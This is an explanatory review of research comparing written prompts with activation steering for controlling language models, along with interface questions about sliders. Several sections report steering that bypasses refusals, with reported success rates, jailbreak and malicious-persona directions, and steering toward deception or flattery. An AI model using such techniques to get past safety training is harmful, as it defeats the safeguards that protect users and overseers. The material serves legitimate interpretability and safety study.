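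The same argument covers directions computed as a difference of means, because these depend smoothly on the same weights, but it requires at least two examples in each group. With a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", adding the full difference to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". Mishra and colleagues prove that even then the match almost surely breaks at the next token if steering continues. They also assume that the examples vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every example of a group. Prompts for chat models usually open with a fixed marker, which violates the last condition as stated. If both groups share the marker, though, it should cancel in the subtraction and probably does no harm.

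The result was tested on three instruction-trained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, using one direction that controls refusal and another for a malicious persona. The SipIt algorithm can recover a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but on steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

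That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The first position has only as many natural activations as there are tokens, so almost any change to an activation there would produce one that matches none of them. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. This result is more informative because it shows that steering toward a malicious persona had not moved the activations close to those of another prompt of the same length.

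### The same answer from a different state

The theorem concerns exact equality, and it holds for a push of any size. If someone adds a millionth of the usual steering vector, the activation leaves the set that prompts can reach, yet the output stays practically the same. How close a prompt can come matters more for behaviour, but Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. Their proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, whereas computers round them. However, the search failed in the same way on a version of Llama with numbers rounded to 4 bits.

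One of the paper's captions says that steered behaviour is "not exhibited by any real prompt", which is more than the proof shows. Two of the team's experiments suggest otherwise. In one, they gave Llama-3.2-1B an answer that steering had produced and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. This is a trivial way to reproduce the behaviour, because it requires already having the answer, but it shows that identical text can come from different internal states.

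In the other experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the intended behaviour into the prompt. With 32 or more, the model began to behave much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The researchers conclude that the examples work by a different mechanism from steering. They may be right, but the growing distance is weak evidence, because a long prompt changes activations for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Preliminary attempts with an automatic prompt optimiser, and with learned "soft tokens" that correspond to no word, did not reproduce the steered answers.

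Mishra and colleagues conclude that if steering makes a model misbehave in a safety test, it doesn't follow that a user could get the same result with a prompt. This is sensible, but the theorem does little to support it, because it applies equally to models on which prompts succeed. On six of the seven models in one test, a simple text-based attack overcame refusals in at least 77 percent of cases, and steering did so in at least 98 percent. A Llama model with extra training against manipulation provides better evidence. The text attack never worked on it, but steering worked 91 percent of the time. A different prompt might have succeeded, but the result at least shows a difference in behaviour, which the theorem cannot establish.

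### Where an instruction acts

Even if steering reaches states that prompts don't, it might still be unable to do what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* investigates this by measuring how an instruction changes a model's activations. The team had a model answer a question under an instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same question and answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting these activations from the earlier ones gave the instruction's contribution at each token.

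In Llama-3.2-3B, the size of this contribution varied widely across tokens. It was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, while many other tokens hardly changed. The other models and traits showed similar patterns. By contrast, the usual kind of steering adds the same multiple of a direction to every token.

Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR, is the team's attempt to copy the uneven pattern. It lets each activation determine the size of its own push:

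h' = h + a · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

Training sets the direction v and the parameters w and b, but a person can still set a. If w · h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.7 at another, the ReLU turns these into 1.5 and 0. With a = 2, the first activation then moves by 3v and the second does not change.

To train a PSR for a personality trait, the team collected answers the model had written under an instruction. They discarded answers that were incoherent or lacked the trait, then adjusted v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the instructed ones. Because only successful answers remain in the training data, the PSR can work better than the instruction it imitates. A PSR can act on one layer or on all of them.

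The table gives the average results for three traits (malice, flattery and making things up). An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the team adjusted the steering strengths until the steered answers were as coherent as the answers produced by written instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
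| Constant push trained to imitate prompts, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant push trained to imitate prompts, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering can evidently match an instruction on traits like these. Setting the push separately for each token, the idea that motivated the method, is only part of the reason. It added 9 to 25 points when steering acted on one layer, but made little difference when steering acted on all of them. Most of the improvement over difference of means came from training on instructed activations and steering every layer. *Steer Like the LLM* suggests that later layers redistribute a constant push, so that its effects end up roughly where an instruction would have acted.

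The PSR also closely imitated the instruction's effect on the model's internal activations. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the team compared activations under the original instruction with those under the PSR and those under a reworded instruction with the same meaning. From the tenth layer onward, the PSR's activations were closer to the original's than the rewording's were.

Other instructions were harder to copy by steering. IFEval is a benchmark of mechanical requirements, such as avoiding commas or giving the answer a title. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting satisfied 85.7 percent of these requirements, while the strongest version of PSR satisfied 71.9 percent. On three smaller models, that version came within 4 points of prompting. For several kinds of requirement, training hardly reduced the gap between steered and instructed activations, which suggests that the effect of those instructions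 doesn't lie along a single direction.

Some requirements contain a number, such as "include three sections". A PSR has one direction for the whole category, so setting its strength to 3 pushes the model harder in that direction without specifying three sections. When the team excluded such requirements, an all-layer PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

PSR also produced the two wins over prompting on the AxBench benchmark, scoring 0.87 against 0.73 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.12 against 1.08 on Gemma-2-9B, both on the concepts the benchmark draws from layer 20. The smaller model's steered answers included the concept more often but were noticeably less relevant to the request. A more basic limitation is that PSR's training data consist of answers to a prompt, so somebody first has to write an instruction that works at least some of the time.

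### Steering only the start of an answer

An instruction normally comes before the answer, whereas steering a model's internal features usually acts on every token it writes. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (4 October 2026), Zhu and Zhu ask whether steering could also act only briefly at the start.

They begin with the attention step. A layer has several attention heads, and each computes a weighted average:

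output = Σ aⱼcⱼ / Σ aⱼ

In this formula, aⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j, and cⱼ is the information the token contributes. Suppose the last word of a request has weight 1 and contribution 2, and the words before it have a total weight of 4 and contribute 0. Adding an instruction token with weight 3 and contribution 6 makes the output (1·2 + 3·6 + 4·0) / 8 = 2.5. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by changing the last word's activation so that the word has weight 4 and contribution 5, which gives (4·5 + 4·0) / 8 = 2.5.

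Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable push exists for one head in one layer, provided that some change to an activation alters its weight but not its contribution. The result assumes that all other activations stay fixed. A push calculated for one later token also works for some others, but the possible error grows as their activations become less similar to that token's. Longer instructions and steering more tokens both make the match harder to maintain. Measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, showed the same pattern. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering can match a prompt throughout a model.

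Their theorem is compatible with the one by Mishra and colleagues. The altered last word may well have an activation that no prompt would produce, but a head outputs an average, and different activations can have the same average.

Zhu and Zhu then test a method called Prefix Steering, which is much simpler than the proof. It adds an ordinary difference-of-means direction at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and adds nothing after that. Adding the direction once requires more strength than adding it repeatedly. To approximate a strength of *a* on several tokens, Zhu and Zhu multiply *a* by the total attention on those tokens and divide by the attention on the one token where the direction is added. If five tokens receive equal attention, the single addition needs a strength of 5*a*.

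Zhu and Zhu tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or as plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control from steering every token, and the models lost less accuracy on standard exams. Some of the damage in earlier comparisons, including the exam answers lost under Auto Steer, may therefore come from steering every token. However, Zhu and Zhu tested additive steering only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and steering every token might have done better at a strength in between.

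Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so the instruction to use plain text goes against that tendency. If they are right, steering is most useful where an instruction conflicts with what the model would otherwise do.

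It isn't clear why the effect of such a brief push lasts. In one example, steering the last token of the prompt made the model begin its answer with "Sorry", and a model that has just written "Sorry" is likely to go on to refuse, so the text itself could sustain the effect. This explanation is less convincing for the mathematics problems, where the formatted answer comes after a long stretch of reasoning. The push might instead change some internal state that persists. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

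### Setting an activation by editing a description

With both PSR and Prefix Steering, a person ultimately adjusts the model by setting a number. The natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic, instead lets a person change an activation by rewriting a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to several Claude models.

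The system consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives a single activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, R, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation. Training tries to make the second activation match the first, by minimising

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

averaged over a large number of activations. An SAE is trained on a similar objective, but it has to describe every activation with entries from a fixed dictionary, whereas the verbaliser can write anything that fits in about 500 tokens.

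Without further training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because the model had never received one of its own later activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the text that had led to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, while training the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance, meaning that their squared error was 20 to 40 percent of that of always guessing the average activation.

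This objective doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two networks could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

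A rhyme provides the clearest example of control. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout that description. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

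Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then scaled this difference to the length of the model's activation and added it at the line break only:

h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With two numbers per activation, the original description might give the reconstruction (0.5, 0.8) and the edited one (0.8, 0.4). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If the original activation h is (6, 8), its length is 10, so with a strength α of 0.5, the push has length 5. Scaling the difference to that length gives (3, −4), and adding it to h gives the new activation, (9, 4). Subtracting the two reconstructions removes their shared errors, and adding the scaled difference to h preserves whatever the description left out.

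In one case, the model now wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer ended the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50 percent, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

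The rhyme is flawed as evidence because a push computed from text full of the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned the line. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random push of the same kind. Every answer was still a number. The edited words did not name the numbers the model chose, so the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the situation. However, the effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers before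 any steering, and the team could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

Any of these descriptions may also be partly invented. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false statements were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so editing an invented detail should usually change the activation less than editing a true one. This is only an average tendency, and it gives little assurance about any particular edit.

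Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the edits to test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They say they did not aim to beat existing steering methods, and they did not compare the edits with prompts. For the rhyme, the edit would compare poorly with a prompt, since one could just ask for a couplet about a mouse. The computation required is another obstacle. The reinforcement learning for one open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

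HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025 for controlling models, uses a trained language model to turn a written request into a steering vector. Users don't need a description of an existing activation or a feature from a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call HyperSteer the closest precedent for their reconstructor. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that it scored 0.74 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.09 with Gemma-2-9B, slightly above prompting's 0.73 and 1.08. A written request can therefore work about as well when it is converted into a change to the model's activations as when it is given as a prompt.

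### How much of the choice is left

Comparisons of prompting and steering usually combine two decisions. A person can express a request in words or as a number, and the request can enter the model as tokens or as a change to activations. HyperSteer takes words and changes activations. PSR starts with a written instruction and turns it into an adjustable setting. For broad qualities such as tone or a personality trait, people can increasingly make the two decisions separately, so the labels "language" and "features" don't describe the options very well.

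The difference between the channels matters more for requests with several parts or exact quantities. A user can ask for three sections in a prompt, then change "three" to "four" by editing one word. The PSR results show that steering with a single direction works poorly for such requests, although HyperSteer and other methods that compute a new push for each request may not have this problem. The difference also matters to users without access to a model's activations, who can only write prompts. No prompt can reproduce a steered activation exactly, but this gives little reason to prefer either channel, since people care about what the model writes, and very different activations can lead to the same words.

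## Can a complex goal be set with dials?

Suppose someone tells an AI agent, a model that can run commands and spend money as well as write, to "move the database, leave the live system alone, and ask before spending more than $500." This fifteen-word instruction contains an action with its object (move the database), an exception (the live system), a condition (if the cost would pass a limit), a number ($500) and an order of steps (ask before spending).

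To give the same order with feature dials, a person would pick directions from a dictionary and add them up:

h' = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Suppose a person wants the model to move a database and leave the live system alone, and the dictionary has directions for moving, for leaving alone, for databases and for live systems. The person adds all four. The opposite job, "move the live system and leave the database alone", uses the same four directions and so has the same sum, which doesn't show which action goes with which object. A direction for the whole phrase "moving a database" would solve this, but just 20 actions and 50 objects make 1,000 such phrases, and somebody would have to find a direction for each.

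The order of steps is lost for the same reason, since adding "ask" and "spend" gives the same sum in either order. A dial can't express the number either. Steering strength measures the size of a push, so setting a spending dial to 500 would only wreck the text. Prompt Steering Replacement had the same problem with "include three sections". A constant push also can't express the condition, because it acts the same way whether the bill is $5 or $5,000.

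A sum of directions can express inclinations that would help with the job, such as being more cautious, asking more readily or spending less. But an agent more inclined to ask might still ask about a $5 charge and not about a $5,000 one.

This limit applies to sums of named concepts, not to activations in general. When a model reads the sentence and acts on it correctly, its activations must somehow encode the difference between moving the database and moving the live system. HyperSteer turns a written request into a push on the activations, which might also encode some of that difference, but the user still has to write the request in sentences.

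### Why dials interfere

Even inclinations don't add up cleanly. Let v₁ be a direction for caution and v₂ one for asking questions, both of length 1, with an overlap (cosine similarity) of 0.4. Adding 2 units of caution also raises the reading on asking by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. To raise caution by 2 and leave asking where it was, a person needs amounts a and b that satisfy

a + 0.4b = 2
0.4a + b = 0

The second equation gives b = −0.4a. Putting that into the first gives 0.84a = 2, so a is about 2.38 and b is about −0.95. The person has to turn the second dial down to keep its reading from changing.

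At this overlap, the correction lengthens the combined push only slightly, from 2 to 2.18. At an overlap of 0.9, the amounts become 10.5 and −9.5 and the length rises to 4.6, which matters because large pushes damage the text.

*ORBIT* (2026) reports overlaps of this size, with a similarity of 0.46 between the directions for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert. If all four directions had length 1, adding 2 units each of casual and empathetic would raise both readings by 2.92, while adding 2 units each of concise and expert would raise both by only 1.1. Raw steering vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate a plain sum.

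Some combinations work much better. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that the directions for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting past a model's refusals) were nearly at right angles to each other, and that people could add them without one overwriting another. However, results with all three varied more from language to language. The parts of a single goal are often more closely related than language and conciseness are. For example, caution, thrift and asking permission seem likely to overlap.

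One remedy, which *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes, subtracts from the second direction whatever it shares with the first:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁)v₁

Turning up v₂′ doesn't change the reading on v₁, but turning up v₁ still raises the reading on the original v₂. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the space so that all the chosen directions are at right angles. This removes the interference but may also change what the dials control. For example, if asking questions is part of being cautious, a caution dial without that part isn't quite what the person wanted.

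No transformation can make every dial independent when there are more features than dimensions. For example, if three directions of equal length lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one is the sum of the outer two, so its reading always equals the sum of theirs. Raising each outer reading by 1 therefore raises the middle one by 2. A large SAE's dictionary has the same problem, because it has millions of features in a space of far fewer dimensions. A person who sets three dials can usually get all three readings exactly right, but cannot control how the millions of others change.

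### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured which of 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, respond to steering. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means from 200 examples at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared steering with a one-line prompt ("You are", followed by a description). GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

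| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (such as extraversion) | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (such as deception, flattery) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock personas (such as pirate, vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (such as Einstein) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering's results varied too much across formatting habits for a single verdict. It produced double spacing well but often did worse than the prompt for capital letters. The misalignment scores also varied widely around their average. Compared with prompting, steering raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, by over 60 points, but its psychopathy score was lower than that of the Llama prompt.

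Bas and Novak attribute the pattern to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. A push can change how a model talks, but a "Marie Curie" push doesn't supply the facts of her life. On this account, a dial might handle a disposition like "ask before spending" but not a fact like "$500".

The explanation is plausible, but the study firmly supports only part of it. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, stock personas reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits reached lower ones, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Public figures came last in both the table and this test. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and they acknowledge that other behaviours might respond better at other layers and that an AI judge may reward caricature.

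Steering had severe side effects. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was GPT-4.1, and coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. Many steered answers displayed the trait but didn't address the question. The traits peaked at low or moderate settings and faded at higher ones. Bas and Novak also couldn't predict which dials would work. How strongly the positive and negative examples differed had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.045).

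### Directions taken from instructions

"Format the output as JSON" (a notation for data) is closer to a real order than "be extraverted". In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such instructions into directions in the model's activations. They averaged the activations at the last token for the same requests with and without the instruction, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. For formats, they then set the activation along that direction to its average value under the written instruction.

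In four small models, steering alone raised compliance with format requirements from roughly 10 percent to 30 percent. The written instruction alone achieved between 60 and 90 percent, and adding steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models. So the steering directions convey some of the instruction, but much less than the written text does.

One of the failures was on the requirement to end with a particular sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The sentence differs from request to request, so a direction averaged over all of them probably keeps the idea of a set ending but loses the words. A spending limit would have the same problem, because averaging over orders with limits of $50, $500 and $5,000 would leave only the idea that there is a limit.

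The method worked better for length. Stolfo and colleagues built one direction from requests to be brief and varied its strength on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Asked for a film plot, the model wrote 324 words without the direction, 228 at strength 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. The direction therefore worked as a dial for brevity, although no setting corresponded to "three sentences". When the prompt stated a maximum of one to five sentences, adding the direction at strength 20 improved compliance at every limit.

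Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction from instructions to avoid a given word, but adding it made the word more likely to appear. The direction apparently reflected the mention of the word more strongly than the instruction to avoid it. Subtracting a direction computed from instructions to include the word worked better. In one case, this removed "step" from an answer after a written ban had failed to.

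Subtraction works here because avoiding a word means using it less. But an agent told to "leave the live system alone" has to keep track of the live system to avoid touching it, so turning down that concept could make an accident more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 toward two requirements at once, such as writing in lowercase and avoiding a certain word, and compliance with both improved. They added each direction at its own layer because earlier research had found that merging directions into one mostly fails. They expect problems when the requirements conflict.

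### Adding an "if"

A condition needs something that can switch a dial on and off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such a switch from a second direction, which serves only to detect a kind of request:

h' = h + f · a · v

Here v is the direction for refusing and a is its strength. The software compares the activation with the detecting direction. It sets f to 1 if their similarity passes a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Once f becomes 1, the push stays on for the rest of the answer.

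Without the switch, a small Qwen model with the refusal dial turned up refused a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro. With the switch, it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little safety training, the method raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on 450 harmful requests and from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on 500 harmless ones.

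Lee and colleagues then combined detectors. The rule "if the request is about hate speech or legal advice, refuse" joins two detectors with "or". Reversing a detector's comparison gives "if the request is not about health, refuse", which also blocked topics not used to build the detector. In most categories, these rules kept a model to one subject better than a prompt did. They worked best for distinct subjects, so a detector for hate speech gave cleaner results than one for legal opinions. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere with each other.

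This recovers part of what the sum had lost. However, the logic sits in ordinary software around the model, and the direction only detects a topic. Lee and colleagues found their thresholds by automatic search, and in Hermes 2 Pro the best rule for detecting harmful requests was a similarity *below* 0.048 at layer 7, a number that has no meaning to a human reader. A similar detector might detect that the agent is about to spend money, but it is much less likely to be able to distinguish $499 from $501. A programmer who wants to enforce a $500 limit can have the payment software stop every charge above it, without a dial.

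### "Concept algebra"

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, argues that dials disappoint because researchers look for them in models that weren't designed to have them. In its own model, Steerling-8B, every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post on the company's site, Nguyen (2026) claims that this layer lets users add, remove and combine concepts while the model runs, which the post calls "concept algebra". In one example, the model normally continued "Things to do before you start" with advice on installing software, and injecting a concept for tenancy law is meant to turn the text toward landlords and tenants.

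The design does remove one source of unpredictability. The model's score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of its concepts, so if one concept adds 2 to the score for "lease" and another adds 1, together they add 3. Their effects on a whole text may not add up this way, because each new token affects the ones after it.

The company's own test covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and an AI judge scored the results. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes both steered scores as high and gives a harmonic mean of 0.997. If the scale runs from 0 to 2, as on AxBench, a concept score of 0.783 is less than half of the maximum. The figures also can't be compared with AxBench's, because the harmonic mean matches the one calculated from the two averages, whereas AxBench combines the scores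 for each answer before averaging.

Nguyen reports no comparison with a prompt and no scores for combinations of concepts, though the word "algebra" suggests there would be some. Steerling-8B has had no instruction training, so it couldn't follow the database instruction in words either. Adding and removing concepts still gives a user no way to specify which of two systems to move.

### What a good dial would have to show

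Most steering studies report whether a push produced more of the target. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes six measurements that come closer to what people expect of a control:

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Reachability | How close the behaviour comes to a chosen target at the planned strength |
| Reversal | Whether the opposite push takes the behaviour back to its starting point |
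| Dose response | Whether progress toward the target rises steadily with strength |
| Feedback control | Whether a controller can reach several targets by adjusting only the strength |
| Preservation | How little the output changes on unrelated prompts |
| Reuse | How well the dial works on prompts that played no part in building it |

Zhang tried these on GPT-2 small and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, adjusting at most eight places inside the model in the main tests. On multiple-choice exam questions, Zhang tried to shift the model's preference for one answer by a set amount. When the directions were computed from each test question's own pair of activations, feedback reached 38 to 47 of 48 targets. With fixed directions, averaged over training questions, it reached 7 or 8, and 3 to 6 of the targets had needed no push. In half of the fixed-direction runs on science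 questions, turning the dial up moved the preference steadily the wrong way.

A usable dial has to be fixed, because the other kind requires two versions of every question in advance. The exam task is a hard case for fixed dials, though, because the favoured letter changes from question to question, and averaging over questions probably mixes pushes toward A with pushes toward C. Fixed directions did better on sentiment, where they recovered on average about 94 percent of the intended shift on new prompts (with large differences between runs), but they never passed the reversal test.

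In all 48 runs on refusal, the refusal reading rose with every increase in strength, but no run came close enough to the target at the planned setting, and none passed the reversal test. Preservation was also poor, as no run on the exam questions or on sentiment stayed within Zhang's admittedly strict limit for changes on unrelated prompts.

The experiments are small, with at most a few dozen prompts per run, and they provide better evidence about the measurements than about steering in general. The list also lacks a test of whether two dials keep their separate effects when someone turns both, which matters for a goal with several parts.

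### What the sentence leaves open

The order about the database is ambiguous. The company may have three databases, which would make it unclear which one to move. If the live system reads from that database, nobody can move it and leave the live system alone. "More than $500" could apply to each purchase or to the whole job, and a transfer that costs $60 an hour passes $500 after about eight hours and twenty minutes without any single charge near the limit. The writer also leaves out requirements they take for granted, for example that the data should arrive complete and that the agent shouldn't delete the original before checking the copy.

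These faults are separate from the difficulty of putting a taste into words, and from a model's disobeying an instruction it understands. Most of them are easy to fix, because the agent can ask which database the person means and the person can add a clause to the instruction. Neither fix is possible with an internal direction for caution, which has no clauses.

Written instructions are also imprecise about degree, since a phrase like "a bit more formal" has no agreed size. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested how well prompts can change qualities of a text, such as reading difficulty and formality, by a requested amount. Larger and newer models within a family came somewhat closer to the request, but every model, including GPT-4.1, also severely changed qualities that the prompt had not mentioned. More detailed prompts, including ones with a scale from 1 to 10,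 helped only a little. So, at least in models of early 2025, asking for a change in one quality can also change others, much as adjusting a direction can. A person who asks for harder vocabulary may also get a stiffer tone, and has no equation for calculating the correction, as there is for two overlapping directions.

### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978) that giving machines orders in ordinary language was a mistake. The *BibTeX index* of his papers lists the short essay as privately circulated.

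Supporters of programming in natural language hoped to shift work from people to machines. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so a badly chosen interface can add to the work on both sides. He also argued that formal notation helps its users, because a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules automatically exclude most kinds of nonsense. In his account, Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal, and symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He thought a native tongue feels natural largely because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He suspected that machines taking orders in Dutch or English would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

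Machines that take instructions in ordinary language were certainly difficult to make, but instruction training has made them far easier to use than Dijkstra expected. He pictured a machine that carries out orders literally, so the person has to supply every detail. A language model fills in many of the details from what people usually mean. A capable agent asked to move a database may well copy the data and check the copy without being told to. The agent still uses formal notation, because it moves the database by writing commands in a programming language, and the computer still rejects commands that break the language's rules.

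His point about nonsense is stronger. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, stops at many kinds of mistake and reports them. A model will usually do something plausible with any sentence, even a contradictory order to move the live system's own database without touching the live system. This ability to fill gaps makes models very easy to use, but if the model guesses wrong, the person may not notice the gap in their instructions until the site goes down.

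Dijkstra valued formal notation because its rules distinguish legitimate statements from meaningless ones. Dials replace words with numbers, but they have no such rules. A dial can be set to any number, and nothing marks 40 units of caution as an error until the model's text becomes incoherent.

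## Do sliders help people who cannot put a wish into words?

Someone rereading a draft of a retirement speech may know only that it sounds wrong, whereas someone who needs a database moved knows what they want done. The speechwriter can ask for almost any change in words, but must first work out which change they want and how to describe it. Supporters of sliders argue that a control labelled "formality" or "warmth" removes much of this work, because the writer can see the option, try it and decide whether the text improves.

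### Recall and recognition

Interface designers distinguish recall, which means retrieving something from memory, from recognition, which means identifying it on sight. People use recognition to choose from a menu and recall to type at a blank command line, and a long-standing design rule favours recognition because it takes less effort. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, apply the rule to language models, where users face a blank chat box and have to recall what to ask for. The paper also cites Paul Slovic's argument that people often construct their preferences from the options in front of them. If he is right, some writers can't recall what they want because they haven't formed a preference yet.

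In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) explain the difficulty more fully, starting from two older terms in design theory. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person intends and the actions a system offers, and the gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's output and the person's understanding of it. A language model narrows the gulf of execution because users don't have to find the right button. But they now have to form a detailed intention and foresee what the model will do with it. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a vague intention and an effective prompt the gulf of envisioning.

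Their example is a toast for a friend called Taylor. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" tends to produce something generic. In a better prompt, the user explains that Taylor is their best friend and is retiring, and asks for about five minutes of heartwarming text with some humour and a mention of golf. The user who writes the short prompt may not have planned what a toast should contain (the capability gap), may not know which words will get it from the model (the instruction gap), or may not have a clear enough idea of a good toast to judge the result (the intentionality gap). A humour slider could help with the wording, and trying it could help the user form an opinion, but it couldn't supply the fact that Taylor plays golf.

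Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people fixate on the first solution they see and polish it instead of looking for a better one. Sliders attached to a finished draft might even make this worse by encouraging people to polish it. Words can also help people recognize what they want. A chatbot could ask who the audience is, as Subramonyam and colleagues suggest, or offer three different toasts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls for both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better.

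Feature dials don't automatically let people recognize what they want instead of having to recall it, either, because a person facing a dictionary of millions of SAE features has to think of something to search for. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, which describes a simplified interface built on Goodfire's service, reports that existing interfaces overwhelm people with the number of features and possible prompts. In its user tests, laypeople found steering most valuable for creating a persona for a particular purpose.

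### Thirty drafts and up to three sliders

DimSteer avoids the large dictionary by finding a few new sliders for each request. When asked to describe a sudden thunderstorm over a quiet field, it has Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, write 30 different drafts. It averages each draft's activations at layer 21 over all the tokens, which gives one list of numbers per draft. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the lists differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on.

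For example, suppose four drafts have the averages (2, 6), (4, 4), (6, 4) and (8, 6), whose mean is (5, 5). The squared distances from the mean add up to 20 for the first number and 4 for the second. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so the main axis is (1, 0), and it accounts for 83 percent (20/24) of the variation.

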